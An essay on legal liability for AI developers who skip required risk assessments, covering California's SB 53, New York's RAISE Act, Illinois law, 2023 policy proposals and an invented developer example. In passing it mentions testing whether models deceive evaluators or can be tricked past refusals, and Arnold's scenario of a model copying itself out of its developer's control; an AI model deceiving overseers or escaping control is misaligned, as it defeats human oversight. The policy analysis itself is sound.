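# Liability for AI developers who skip required risk assessments

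## Required risk assessments and the basics of liability

Liability is the duty to compensate people one has harmed, and courts enforce it after the harm has happened. A law that requires risk assessments obliges the developer of an AI model to evaluate the model's dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards around them, before release. A court can award damages against a developer even where no statute requires testing, and a regulator can fine a developer for skipping a required test even if nobody was harmed. Both are at issue when a developer releases a model without the required assessment and the model then contributes to an injury or loss. Many 2023 proposals for governing AI called for both liability and required risk assessments.

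Parts of that programme are now law in the United States. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as also having laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish risk frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

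### What the developer has to find out

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Older commercial models were narrow, so one could drive a car or diagnose diseases, but not both. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a foundation model is first trained on data sets containing much of the text on the internet, then trained further to improve its abilities. The resulting model can chat, write software and carry out plans on a computer.

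Frontier models are the most capable of these. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon. Nobody knows whether a model has such a capability until someone has checked, so the duty to check cannot depend on the result. Legislators use computing power as a proxy for capability. California's act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold one-tenth as high, presuming "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic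 Liability*, 2025).

The kind of assessment that Anderljung and colleagues proposed covers what dangerous things a model can do and how controllable it is, meaning how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators try every means they can think of to get the model to do something unwanted, such as write working attack code. This is called red-teaming, and they should do it both during training and immediately afterwards. The results matter only in comparison with what people can do without the model. If a criminal could get the same help from a web search, the model adds little danger, and SB 53 likewise excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. To test controllability, evaluators check whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether it still refuses when a user tries to trick it,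 and whether it can deceive the evaluators.

Outside experts should repeat some of this work and have enough access and time to do it properly. Anderljung and colleagues worried that a shallow audit would give false assurance.

The developer then uses the results to decide whether and how to release the model. If severe risk looks extremely unlikely, it releases the model without special restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, it can release the model but monitor it closely, perhaps for twelve months, and keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) away from risky recipients. If some uses are dangerous and others safe, it adds safeguards, such as checking who its customers are or limiting retraining, and tests whether they work. If it cannot confidently reduce a severe risk, it withholds the model, guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

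California's act is looser and prescribes no particular test. A large developer must write, publish and comply with its own framework, which describes how it sets danger thresholds, assesses models against them, applies mitigations and uses third parties. It must also publish summaries of its assessments and their results. A developer that commits to little in its framework therefore has less to skip, which weakens any rule that bases liability on skipped assessments.

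### Five ways to fall short

The plainest failure is omission: the developer releases the model and never runs the tests.

A late assessment is genuine but finished too late to change the decision. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, developers must publish assessment summaries before or at deployment. This also applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model, so a developer cannot test the original and then rely on those results for a heavily retrained successor.

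An incomplete assessment is done on time but covers too little. The developer might test for biological weapons and leave out cyberattacks, or give outside experts only two days to test a version that no customer will use. This failure is the hardest to judge because every assessment leaves something out.

Sometimes a developer completes a risk assessment but ignores the findings. For example, its evaluators might report that the model will help users break into hospital networks, and managers might release it unchanged. SB 53 requires the developer to describe in its framework how it reviews assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model, and to follow that framework.

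A developer may also complete a required risk assessment but conceal it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Redaction is not in itself concealment, since the law allows a developer to redact text to protect trade secrets or security if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

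These cases differ in what the developer knew. A developer that omits, delays or skimps on its assessment releases a model without knowing what it had a duty to know, which is a "skipped assessment" in the strict sense. A developer that ignores or conceals results already knew what the assessment found. Its conduct may well be worse, and a claimant who obtains the internal report has a far easier case, but its fault is releasing the model or making a false statement rather than skipping the assessment.

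Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If the allegation is right, the public still cannot tell whether OpenAI never did the assessments, has not finished them, or finished them without publishing them. Failure to publish can breach a transparency law in any of these cases, but a person suing over an injury would need to find out which one applies.

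### What a claimant must prove

Tort law is the part of civil law that deals with injuries, and in the United States it is mostly state law. Its most general claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) divides negligence into duty, breach, injury and causation, and the claimant ordinarily has to prove all four.

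Duty is easy to establish, at least for physical harm, because AI developers, like everyone else, owe reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger. A developer breaches that duty by failing to take reasonable care. Skipping a required assessment can help the claimant prove breach, because courts often treat breaking a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from this sort of harm. When the violation is conclusive, the doctrine is called negligence per se.

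The injury has to be of a kind that courts compensate. Courts readily compensate bodily injury and property damage, but they are more reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, such as lost revenue. If a computer worm wrecks a factory's machines, the factory therefore has a stronger claim than a shop that lost a week of sales because its supplier was offline.

Causation has two parts, but-for and proximate. But-for causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach. This is hard to show for a missing assessment because it injures nobody directly; the tests would have had to find the problem, and the developer would have had to fix it. Proximate causation requires a link direct enough to justify liability, which usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, warned that developers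 could escape liability on this ground in both common routes to an AI disaster. A court may treat a criminal's misuse of the model as an intervening cause that breaks the chain of causation, or call the harm unforeseeable if the model shows an ability that nobody expected.

It is unclear how often courts would accept these defences. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that the modern trend is to excuse the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is difficult to argue when AI companies themselves warn of it. But courts can read "foreseeable" broadly or narrowly, and some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse that anyone could foresee. Claimants will keep suing developers anyway, because the developer is often the only defendant with money. The attacker is liable too, but Weil, Pistillo and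 colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, observe that people who misuse AI often cannot pay.

Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause regardless of how careful they were. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, by the law professor Weil, gives the standard examples: a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand and a blaster whose rubble hits you. Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI development the same way. A developer would then owe damages for the harm it caused whether or not it had skipped an assessment. It would still have a reason to test, because fewer disasters would mean less to pay in damages. However, courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to apply it to makers of dangerous objects once the objects are no longer in the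 makers' possession.

Product liability falls somewhere in between. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that it was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. In principle, the claimant need not prove carelessness, but in practice some tests for a defect closely resemble negligence. Product liability focuses more on the finished product than on how it was developed, so a skipped assessment would matter mainly as evidence. It is also unsettled whether a model is a "product" at all. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided the question for software, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Product liability would also exclude harm from stolen models, models that a company uses only internally and many models that it gives away.

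### Damages and penalties

A claimant who wins receives damages. Compensatory damages aim to put the injured person back where they were before the harm. In the Congressional Research Service's example, someone who carelessly destroys $3,000 of property may owe $3,000. For especially bad conduct, a court may add punitive damages to punish the wrongdoer.

Unlike in a private lawsuit, a public authority brings a penalty case and the money goes to the government. The authority has to show a violation, which can exist without any injury, so it does not have to prove that the missing assessment caused harm. The authority can also act before anyone sues. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over incidents resulting from the operations of the company and its models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,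 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a formal investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding of guilt.

The penalties are small. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York cut its maximum penalties from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones. California's cap is $1m per violation. Damages increase with the harm instead of following a set schedule.

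### An invented developer

van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse. Within months someone uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage, which that person could not have done without the system. They think it plausible that the company is liable under existing law. The example below has the same shape, with larger numbers, and every figure in it is invented.

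Larkfield is an AI developer. A statute requires it to assess its new model for cyberattack misuse before release. (The statute is invented too, and broader than SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. A human attacker who uses the model as an assistant may fall outside it.) The facts are these:

- The assessment costs $50m, including the profit that Larkfield loses through delay.
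- Without it, there is a 1% chance that attackers exploit a flaw in the model's safeguards and cause $20bn of harm, all of it of a kind that courts compensate.
- With it, Larkfield would find and fix the flaw 60% of the time.
- Larkfield can pay at most $4bn.

Without the assessment, Larkfield faces a 1% chance of causing $20bn of harm, an expected harm of $200m. The assessment would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected harm to $80m. It costs $50m and removes $120m of expected harm, a net gain of $70m, so Larkfield ought to do it.

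A court in a negligence case might reason similarly. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision against a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court did not accept common practice as an excuse, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost without one.

The calculation is different for Larkfield, because it pays the $50m itself while the $20bn is other people's money. If skipping the assessment has no legal consequence, Larkfield saves $50m. If it is certain to pay a $1m penalty, it still comes out $49m ahead. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed $100m for skipping to cost Larkfield more, on average, than doing the assessment.

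Suppose instead that Larkfield were strictly liable and could pay in full. It would expect to owe $200m if it skipped the assessment and $80m if it did not, so it would spend the $50m. Negligence could give it an even stronger incentive. If claimants could always prove breach and causation, Larkfield would expect to owe the full $200m if it skipped the assessment, and nothing if it did a careful one, even when the flaw slipped through. If claimants usually failed to prove them, the incentive would be very weak. But Larkfield is partly judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all that a court could award, and claimants could not collect $16bn of the $20bn. Which legal rules would then get Larkfield to spend the $50m?

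## What was proposed in 2023

One way to get Larkfield to spend the $50m is to weaken its position in court if it doesn't. This idea predates the 2023 debate. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. The companies behind a system that hurt someone would be strictly liable unless the system was certified, in which case they would be liable only for negligence.

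### A certificate that changes the lawsuit

Scherer, a practising lawyer, sketched a statute called the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. A developer that wanted a certificate would first test its system in a closed environment, under rules that might forbid connecting it to a network or putting it in a robot. It would then give the agency the complete source code, the test results and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would run its own tests and apply published standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm and whether people could keep the system under control.

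Companies would not have to apply for certification. Scherer did not want the agency to be able to ban products, as the US Food and Drug Administration can, because he thought that would stifle innovation. A company could lawfully sell an uncertified system but would be strictly liable for harm it caused. That liability would also be joint and several, meaning that a claimant could collect the full damages from any one of the responsible companies, which would then have to recover the others' shares itself. Because distributors, sellers and operators could be liable as well as the developer, he expected them to examine an uncertified system carefully before taking it on.

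Suppose the $50m assessment is what Larkfield needs for a certificate, and Larkfield could pay any award in full. Without a certificate, it would expect to owe $200m. With one, it would expect to owe nothing as long as it had been careful, so getting certified would leave it $150m better off. If strict liability applied to every system, certified or not, Larkfield would still expect to owe $80m after the assessment and would gain only $70m by doing it. The certificate more than doubles the gain from doing the assessment, but victims would bear the remaining $80m of expected harm themselves, because they can recover compensation only if they prove carelessness.

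Scherer proposed that the agency run a fund for people who won a negligence case over a certified system but found every company involved insolvent. He described no such fund for uncertified systems, whose victims could win more easily but might have nobody to collect from.

Under this scheme, developers are strictly liable if their system lacks a certificate, whether or not they skipped an assessment. A developer that tested thoroughly but never applied for a certificate would be strictly liable, while one that got a thin assessment past the agency would be liable only for negligence. The advantage is that courts would not have to decide whether the testing was good enough. They would still have to decide whether the version that caused the harm was the certified one, and Scherer proposed a pretrial hearing for that. If someone had modified the system beyond what its certificate covered,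 the point of modification would determine which defendants were strictly liable and which were liable only for negligence. Such hearings could become routine for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, although Scherer also suggested a faster route for certifying new versions.

He gave the safety decision to an agency because its staff would know the field, whereas jurors hear from experts the two sides choose and pay. A single lawsuit also shows little of a technology's overall risks and benefits. But he was not sure that his scheme was strong enough. If AI posed a catastrophic risk, he wrote, something like drug approval might be necessary, with no sales until the agency agreed.

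### Six proposals from 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) in April, a few weeks after calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. Anderljung and colleagues followed in July. In September, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, set out a short framework for a federal AI law. In October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for governments to prepare for sudden advances in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. (*Science* published the final version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.) Arnold, then at the Legal Priorities Project, made recommendations to the Senate on November 8. On November 17, Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) argued that nobody should build general-purpose AI that outperforms people.

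They disagreed about what a developer should have to do before release and about who should hold it to account:

| Proposal | Assessment | What triggers liability | Standard | Who may sue | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer | Voluntary testing and certification | Harm | Negligence with a certificate, strict liability without | Injured people | An agency that certifies but cannot ban |
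| Future of Life Institute | Compulsory outside audit and certificate before deployment | Harm | Strict liability | Not specified | National AI agencies |
| Anderljung and colleagues | The developer's own tests plus outside experts | No liability rule | None | Nobody | An authority with penalties, perhaps licences |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Testing before deployment, as a licence condition | Breaches of privacy or civil rights, and other recognised harm | Not specified | Victims and public enforcers | An independent licensing body |
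| Bengio and colleagues | Outside audits and a safety case | Foreseeable and preventable harm; false safety claims | Close to negligence | Not specified | Regulators that set risk limits and can license the most capable systems |
| Arnold | Tests for misuse and for unexpected capabilities | Harm | Strict liability for listed harms, existing law for others | Victims | An agency that updates the duties |
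| Aguirre | Registration of large training runs | No liability in his enforcement plan | None | Nobody | Agencies that cap computing power |

### What would have happened to a developer that skipped

None of the 2023 proposals for liability made it depend on whether the developer had done the required risk assessment. The consequences of skipping an assessment would have come mostly from a regulator.

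Anderljung and colleagues relied entirely on a regulator, which could publicise a violation, fine the developer or bar it from the market. For the riskiest models they considered requiring a licence before release, since a fine comes only after a breach. They suggested that development might need a licence too, because thieves could steal a model before its release. They mentioned liability only in a footnote about narrow systems, such as models that search for toxic compounds. Someone who deliberately builds such a model knows the danger and is therefore much easier to hold liable. The developer of a general-purpose model can more plausibly claim not to have known the danger, and they proposed no civil rule for that case.

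Aguirre objected to building a system, testing it and only then deciding whether to use it. He argued that a company that has spent heavily on a system faces enormous pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal it anyway. He wanted to cap the computation used to train any one model, with GPT-4's roughly 10^25 operations as his reference point, and the speed at which a model runs. Developers would register training runs above a hundredth of the training cap. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep running, so an overseer could stop an unlawful run directly, and a rich developer could not break the limit and pay damages later. None of the plan's four stages involves a lawsuit.

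Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a regulator and private lawsuits as separate measures. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent body and would need a testing programme to hold a licence. Victims would get a private right to sue under the statute when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or did them other harm that courts recognise. If a developer skipped a required test and its chatbot then leaked medical records, the patients would sue over the leak and the regulator would deal with the skipped test. The senators did not specify whether victims would have to prove carelessness, or whether the skipped test would help them do so.

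The Future of Life Institute's stated aim came closer to a rule about skipping assessments. It wanted developers to face a financial cost if they failed to exercise "necessary diligence" in finding and reducing risks. But it recommended strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems for critical functions. Under that rule, Larkfield would owe the same amount for an attack whether it had passed its audit or never hired an auditor.

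The institute did propose other ways to make assessments difficult to skip. An accredited outside auditor would have to certify a high-risk system before it went into use, checking, among other things, whether people could turn it into a weapon. Governments would also refuse a company large amounts of computing power until it had completed a risk assessment, so a developer would need one assessment before training and another before release. The institute was vaguer about lawsuits. It wanted developers to be liable for harm to communities and society as well as to individuals and property, but it did not explain who would sue on society's behalf.

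Bengio and colleagues wanted mandatory risk assessments with "enforceable consequences" and put the burden of proof on the developer. In the final version of their paper, the developer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks stay within acceptable limits, made of claims that evidence could refute. Governments would hold the developer liable if those claims later proved false. Of all the 2023 proposals, this one connects an assessment to liability most closely, but the liability would not apply to a developer that skipped the safety case, because it would have made no claims that could prove false. The regulator would have to catch that developer. It is also unclear whether a false claim would be enough for liability or whether someone would first have to be harmed.

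### Arnold's separate recommendations

Arnold discussed liability in more detail than the others and listed testing duties separately from strict liability. One duty was to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse and to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Another was to test for emergent capabilities, which the developer did not plan or predict, and especially for signs that a model can pursue goals on its own. Congress would write minimum standards for the misuse tests, and an agency would update both duties as techniques improved.

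Developers and some deployers (the companies that put a model to use) would be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precedent, Arnold noted that Congress had already imposed strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. Strict liability would also apply when a model caused harm by acting on its own, for example by copying itself out of its developer's control or altering itself. The statement described such behaviour as a future possibility. AI agents are now ordinary commercial products, so this part of the proposal would matter much more today.

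Some of the $20bn of damage in the Larkfield example might be to power stations and the rest to ordinary shops. Larkfield would owe the power stations' owners compensation whether it had tested or not, because attacks on power stations are on the list. The shop owners would have to sue under existing state law, probably for negligence, and a breach of the duty to test would be valuable evidence in their case. The skipped assessment would therefore make a legal difference only for the damage to shops, which is the less serious part of the harm.

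Even that depends on state claims remaining available. When Congress regulates a field, defendants often argue that the federal statute displaces state claims. Arnold therefore asked for a savings clause, a provision stating that the statute does not displace them. Arnold's reason was that state courts can keep adjusting the standard of care as new harms appear, but the clause would also let claimants use a breach of the federal testing duty in a state negligence case. Arnold and the two senators also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect generative AI.

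Arnold noticed that liability rules can encourage developers to make the wrong choice. If a developer were strictly liable for the misuse of stolen model weights but not of weights it had published, it could escape liability by publishing them, since published weights can't be stolen. Suggested remedies were to let developers apply for a safe harbour, which is a form of liability shield, or to apply the rule only to the largest developers. A developer whose model is in high demand can also avoid the cost of lawsuits by making its small business customers agree to pay it. Arnold wanted Congress to limit such contract terms.

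There was also an argument against tying liability to procedure at all. Arnold reported the view that product liability makes developers less tempted to follow a safety procedure without reducing any risk, because courts look at how safe the product could feasibly have been. If a rule punishes only skipping an assessment, a developer may comply by doing a bad one.

### Why they wanted both

Much of the case rested on who has the information. Arnold argued that developers are best placed to find dangerous capabilities before release, and are often the only people who know enough to spot new ones afterwards. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, partly because they doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate the models themselves. Injured people know the least and may not even know which of several companies was at fault, so Arnold,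 like Scherer, wanted joint and several liability.

This is a good reason to make the developer do the testing. It also shows a weakness in relying on negligence alone, because the evidence of carelessness is in the defendant's files, and a developer that never tested has no test results for a claimant to find. A duty to test creates a record, which claimants would not need under strict liability.

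The proposals also responded to the worry that courts would treat an unexpected capability as unforeseeable and excuse the developer, who might honestly have had no reason to expect it. Language models' overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but Anderljung and colleagues pointed to some skills that had appeared suddenly, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They acknowledged that researchers dispute this. Other abilities emerge only after release, as when users discovered that a model solves problems much better if they tell it to reason step by step.

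Arnold's duty to test for emergent capabilities would weaken that excuse, since a developer legally required to look for surprises can hardly claim that it had no reason to look. Bengio and colleagues addressed the excuse directly by proposing to hold developers responsible for harm they could reasonably foresee and prevent, including harm that foreseeably comes from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. On this view, Larkfield could not defend itself by saying that it did not know about the flaw, because it released a powerful model without finding out what the model would do, and anyone could have foreseen that this was dangerous.

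That reasoning fits a skipped assessment well, but it may also expose developers who did the assessment to liability. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. If so, even the most careful developer releases a model that it cannot fully predict. A court could then find almost any harm foreseeable, and liability would depend on whether the developer could have prevented it. If courts also set a high standard for prevention, the rule would come close to strict liability, and a developer that had tested would be little better off than one that had not.

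The other main reason was that some harm cannot be repaired. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models that could do harm so serious that "ex post remedies will be insufficient", meaning that nothing a court did afterwards would be enough. They cited Meta's LLaMA as an example of how quickly a developer can lose control of a model. Meta let researchers apply for the weights, and within about a week other people had posted them on several websites. Arnold used the same consideration to decide when duties should apply. Heartued that the law should encourage developers to detect and fix harms quickly when people can contain and repair them, but should require more before release when they cannot, as with the disruption of a complex financial system or a model that nobody controls.

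This is an argument for testing and supervision more than for lawsuits, because damages cannot recall leaked weights or bring back the dead. The prospect of liability can still help prevent irreparable harm if it changes what a developer does beforehand. But when liability depends only on harm, as it would under the strict rules proposed by the Future of Life Institute and Arnold, the deterrent is only as strong as the developer's own estimate of the risk. Larkfield's managers should fear a 1% chance of a $20bn disaster. If they have never run the tests, they can easily believe the chance is zero, and strict liability then gives them no reason to start testing.

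## Making liability stricter when an assessment is skipped

Lawmakers who want managers like these to test can attach a consequence to the skipped assessment itself. The main options, in rough order of severity, are these:

1. A public authority fines the developer, and private lawsuits go on as before.
2. Courts treat the violation as carelessness, so claimants no longer have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done.
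3. Courts presume that the model was defective.
4. The developer becomes strictly liable.
5. The developer loses a cap on damages that would otherwise have protected it.

The order is rough, because losing a cap matters only where a cap exists. Like ordinary strict liability, the last four cost the developer nothing unless the model harms somebody who then sues, so managers who see no risk can ignore them. Only the fine applies even if the untested model turns out to be harmless.

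A good rule should be strict with a developer that skipped its assessment and lenient with one that made a clerical mistake. We can check a rule against two versions of Larkfield. The first runs no tests. The second finishes a sound assessment before release and fixes what it finds, but publishes the required summary two days after release. Its assessment would still miss the flaw 40% of the time, so attackers might cause $20bn of harm in either case. If they do, the victims' lawyers will look for any violation they can use.

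### A fine and nothing else

California, New York and Illinois have all chosen the mildest option. The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's SB 53, including its duties to comply with a published framework and to publish assessment summaries by the time of release. In all three states, a large developer owes a civil penalty if it breaches these duties, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a serious incident.

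California's penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, according to Davis Polk. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) then compared all three. For a skipped assessment, these are the differences that matter most:

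| State | In force | Maximum penalty | Private lawsuits over a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026 | $1m per violation | No express bar |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | The act creates no private right to sue |
| Illinois | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | The act creates no private right to sue |

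Illinois is also the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The auditor must describe any material departure from the framework duties, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. From 2028, people injured by a model could therefore learn from the published report that its developer had skipped an assessment.

Suppose all three laws are fully in force. The first Larkfield breaks its framework by running no tests, publishes no summary and falsely states that it followed the framework. California could seek up to $3m for the three violations. New York and Illinois could each seek up to $7m if a court treated the second and third as subsequent violations. Even if every state were certain to find out, the maximum total of $17m would be about a third of the $50m Larkfield saved. New York's original ceilings of $10m and $30m would have allowed that state alone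 to seek up to $70m for the same conduct, making the assessment cheaper than skipping it. California's legislators also reduced their maximum from $10m, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A company with revenue below $500m that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers.

The second Larkfield has also broken the law by publishing late. But the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and none of the three laws sets a minimum. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a separate fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of who owns and runs the company, which gives some idea of a suitable penalty for a late document. A two-day delay in filing that statement would cost $2,000. A fine on this scale is proportionate for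 the second Larkfield, but the problem is that the first Larkfield can afford its fine too.

### Treating the violation as carelessness

Negligence per se lets plaintiffs in private lawsuits use the violation to establish negligence. The standard American account is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the Restatement, someone who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that followed and to protect a class of people that includes the victim.

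Liability for breaking a legal requirement can depend on whether the requirement was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case of 1874, a shipowner had failed to provide the pens that the law required for animals on board, and waves washed a cargo of sheep into the sea. Pens would have saved the sheep, but their owner lost the case because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading.

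California has put the doctrine into a statute. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669*, a court presumes negligence if the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident, and the victim was among the people it was meant to protect. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the judge decides whether the statute covers this type of accident and victim. The jury decides whether the defendant violated it and whether the violation was a substantial factor in the harm. If the jury finds both, it must also find the defendant negligent, unless the violation was excused.

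Other states give a violation different weight. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is only prima facie evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it took reasonable care.

#### Borrowing from a law that victims cannot enforce

Victims can't sue under any of the three frontier laws for a skipped assessment, but that does not rule out negligence per se. Negligence claims existed long before these statutes, and a violation only helps to prove one element of the claim. Courts regularly borrow standards of care from traffic and criminal laws that only the state can enforce. California's jury instruction quotes a decision in which the court described negligence per se as an evidentiary presumption, not a separate cause of action.

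The claimant's argument is easiest in California. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but the law, in AGORA's text, preserves rights and remedies under existing law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves existing remedies, but it rules out any private right of action "associated with violations" of the act. The version of the Illinois law that passed the state's Senate has both provisions. Under either, a developer will argue that a negligence claim based on a violation is a private action that the law bars.

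The narrower reading seems better. Each bar concerns what the act itself creates, and it would be odd to preserve existing remedies but remove one of them without saying so. New York's act also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe, which suggests that the legislature expected people to sue over catastrophes. Still, courts have disagreed about similar laws, including the federal food and drug statute, which private parties cannot enforce. In 2014 Connecticut's highest court held that federal health-privacy rules could inform the standard of care in a patient's negligence case, although those rules give patients no right to sue.

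#### Is a transparency law a safety law?

The purpose of these statutes is a more serious obstacle. California's legislature said it intended "to create more transparency". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A developer could argue that the act exists to inform officials and the public, and that a victim of a cyberattack is in the same position as the owner of the sheep.

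The claimant can reply that the legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers, and that developers must follow their frameworks as well as publish them. This reply is fairly strong if Larkfield ran no tests and so never properly applied its own safeguards, but much weaker if the only violation was a missing web page.

The acts also limit the type of accident. They define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage, from a single incident. The harm to Larkfield's victims would exceed that threshold, assuming the attack was otherwise of a kind the act covers. The harm to a family in a smaller incident might not, even if the same missing test would have prevented it.

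Courts enforce the requirement that the victim belong to the class the statute protects. In the California Supreme Court's *Ramirez v. Nelson* (2008), a worker had died while trimming a tree near a high-voltage line, and his family relied on a criminal statute about work close to such lines. The court held that he was outside the protected class because he himself had broken the statute. Strangers whose computers an attacker wrecks should meet the requirement more easily.

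SB 53 also raises an unusual problem because a developer writes much of its own standard. The jury instruction quotes the reasoning that courts can borrow a statute's standard because a legislature has drawn it from the experience of the community. That reasoning does not apply to a framework written by one company. Negligence per se would also punish a developer that promised a test and skipped it, but not one that never promised the test. A statute that specified the tests would avoid this.

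A developer might also compare the missing assessment to a missing licence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence was not evidence of negligence towards a patient who had become paralysed. The patient still had to show that the treatment was unskilful, since an unlicensed practitioner may be competent. Similarly, a model may be safe even though nobody assessed it. But the comparison is imperfect, because an unlicensed practitioner can still examine the patient, whereas a developer that skips the tests has left out part of the care itself. New York's legislature later changed the rule for unlicensed medicine, and it could do the same for unassessed models.

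#### Excuses

If the doctrine applies, the first Larkfield has little defense. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* (2025) lists the usual excuses, such as incapacity, an emergency that the defendant did not cause, and cases where obeying the law would have been more dangerous than breaking it. The defendant has to prove the excuse. A rival's release date is unlikely to count as an emergency. Larkfield might argue that hospitals urgently needed its model to find holes in their own software, but it would have to show that waiting for the assessment was more dangerous than releasing the model without one.

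The second Larkfield would probably never need an excuse, because its violation did not cause the harm. It had completed its tests, and publishing the summary on time would not have kept the attackers out. The violation might have caused the harm if, during the two-day delay, the attackers had targeted a customer that would have read the summary and switched off the model.

If the delay did matter, Larkfield could try to show that it took reasonable care to comply. The classic example is a railway that must keep its fences clear of snow but, despite working promptly, cannot do so for three days after a blizzard. A failure of the company's web host might also qualify, but a slow legal department probably would not. California allows this excuse only in special cases.

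Negligence per se could be expensive for a developer that skipped the assessment. Suppose Larkfield could pay any award, and its victims could prove everything except carelessness, which they had an even chance of proving. Larkfield would expect to owe $100m without negligence per se and $200m with it. But this increase disappears if the victims cannot show that the missing assessment caused the harm, which they normally still have to prove under negligence per se.

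### Presuming that the model was defective

A presumption of defect shifts the dispute from the developer's conduct to its product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects however careful they were, and it treats software as a product, which is still unsettled in American state courts. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national rules for a while.

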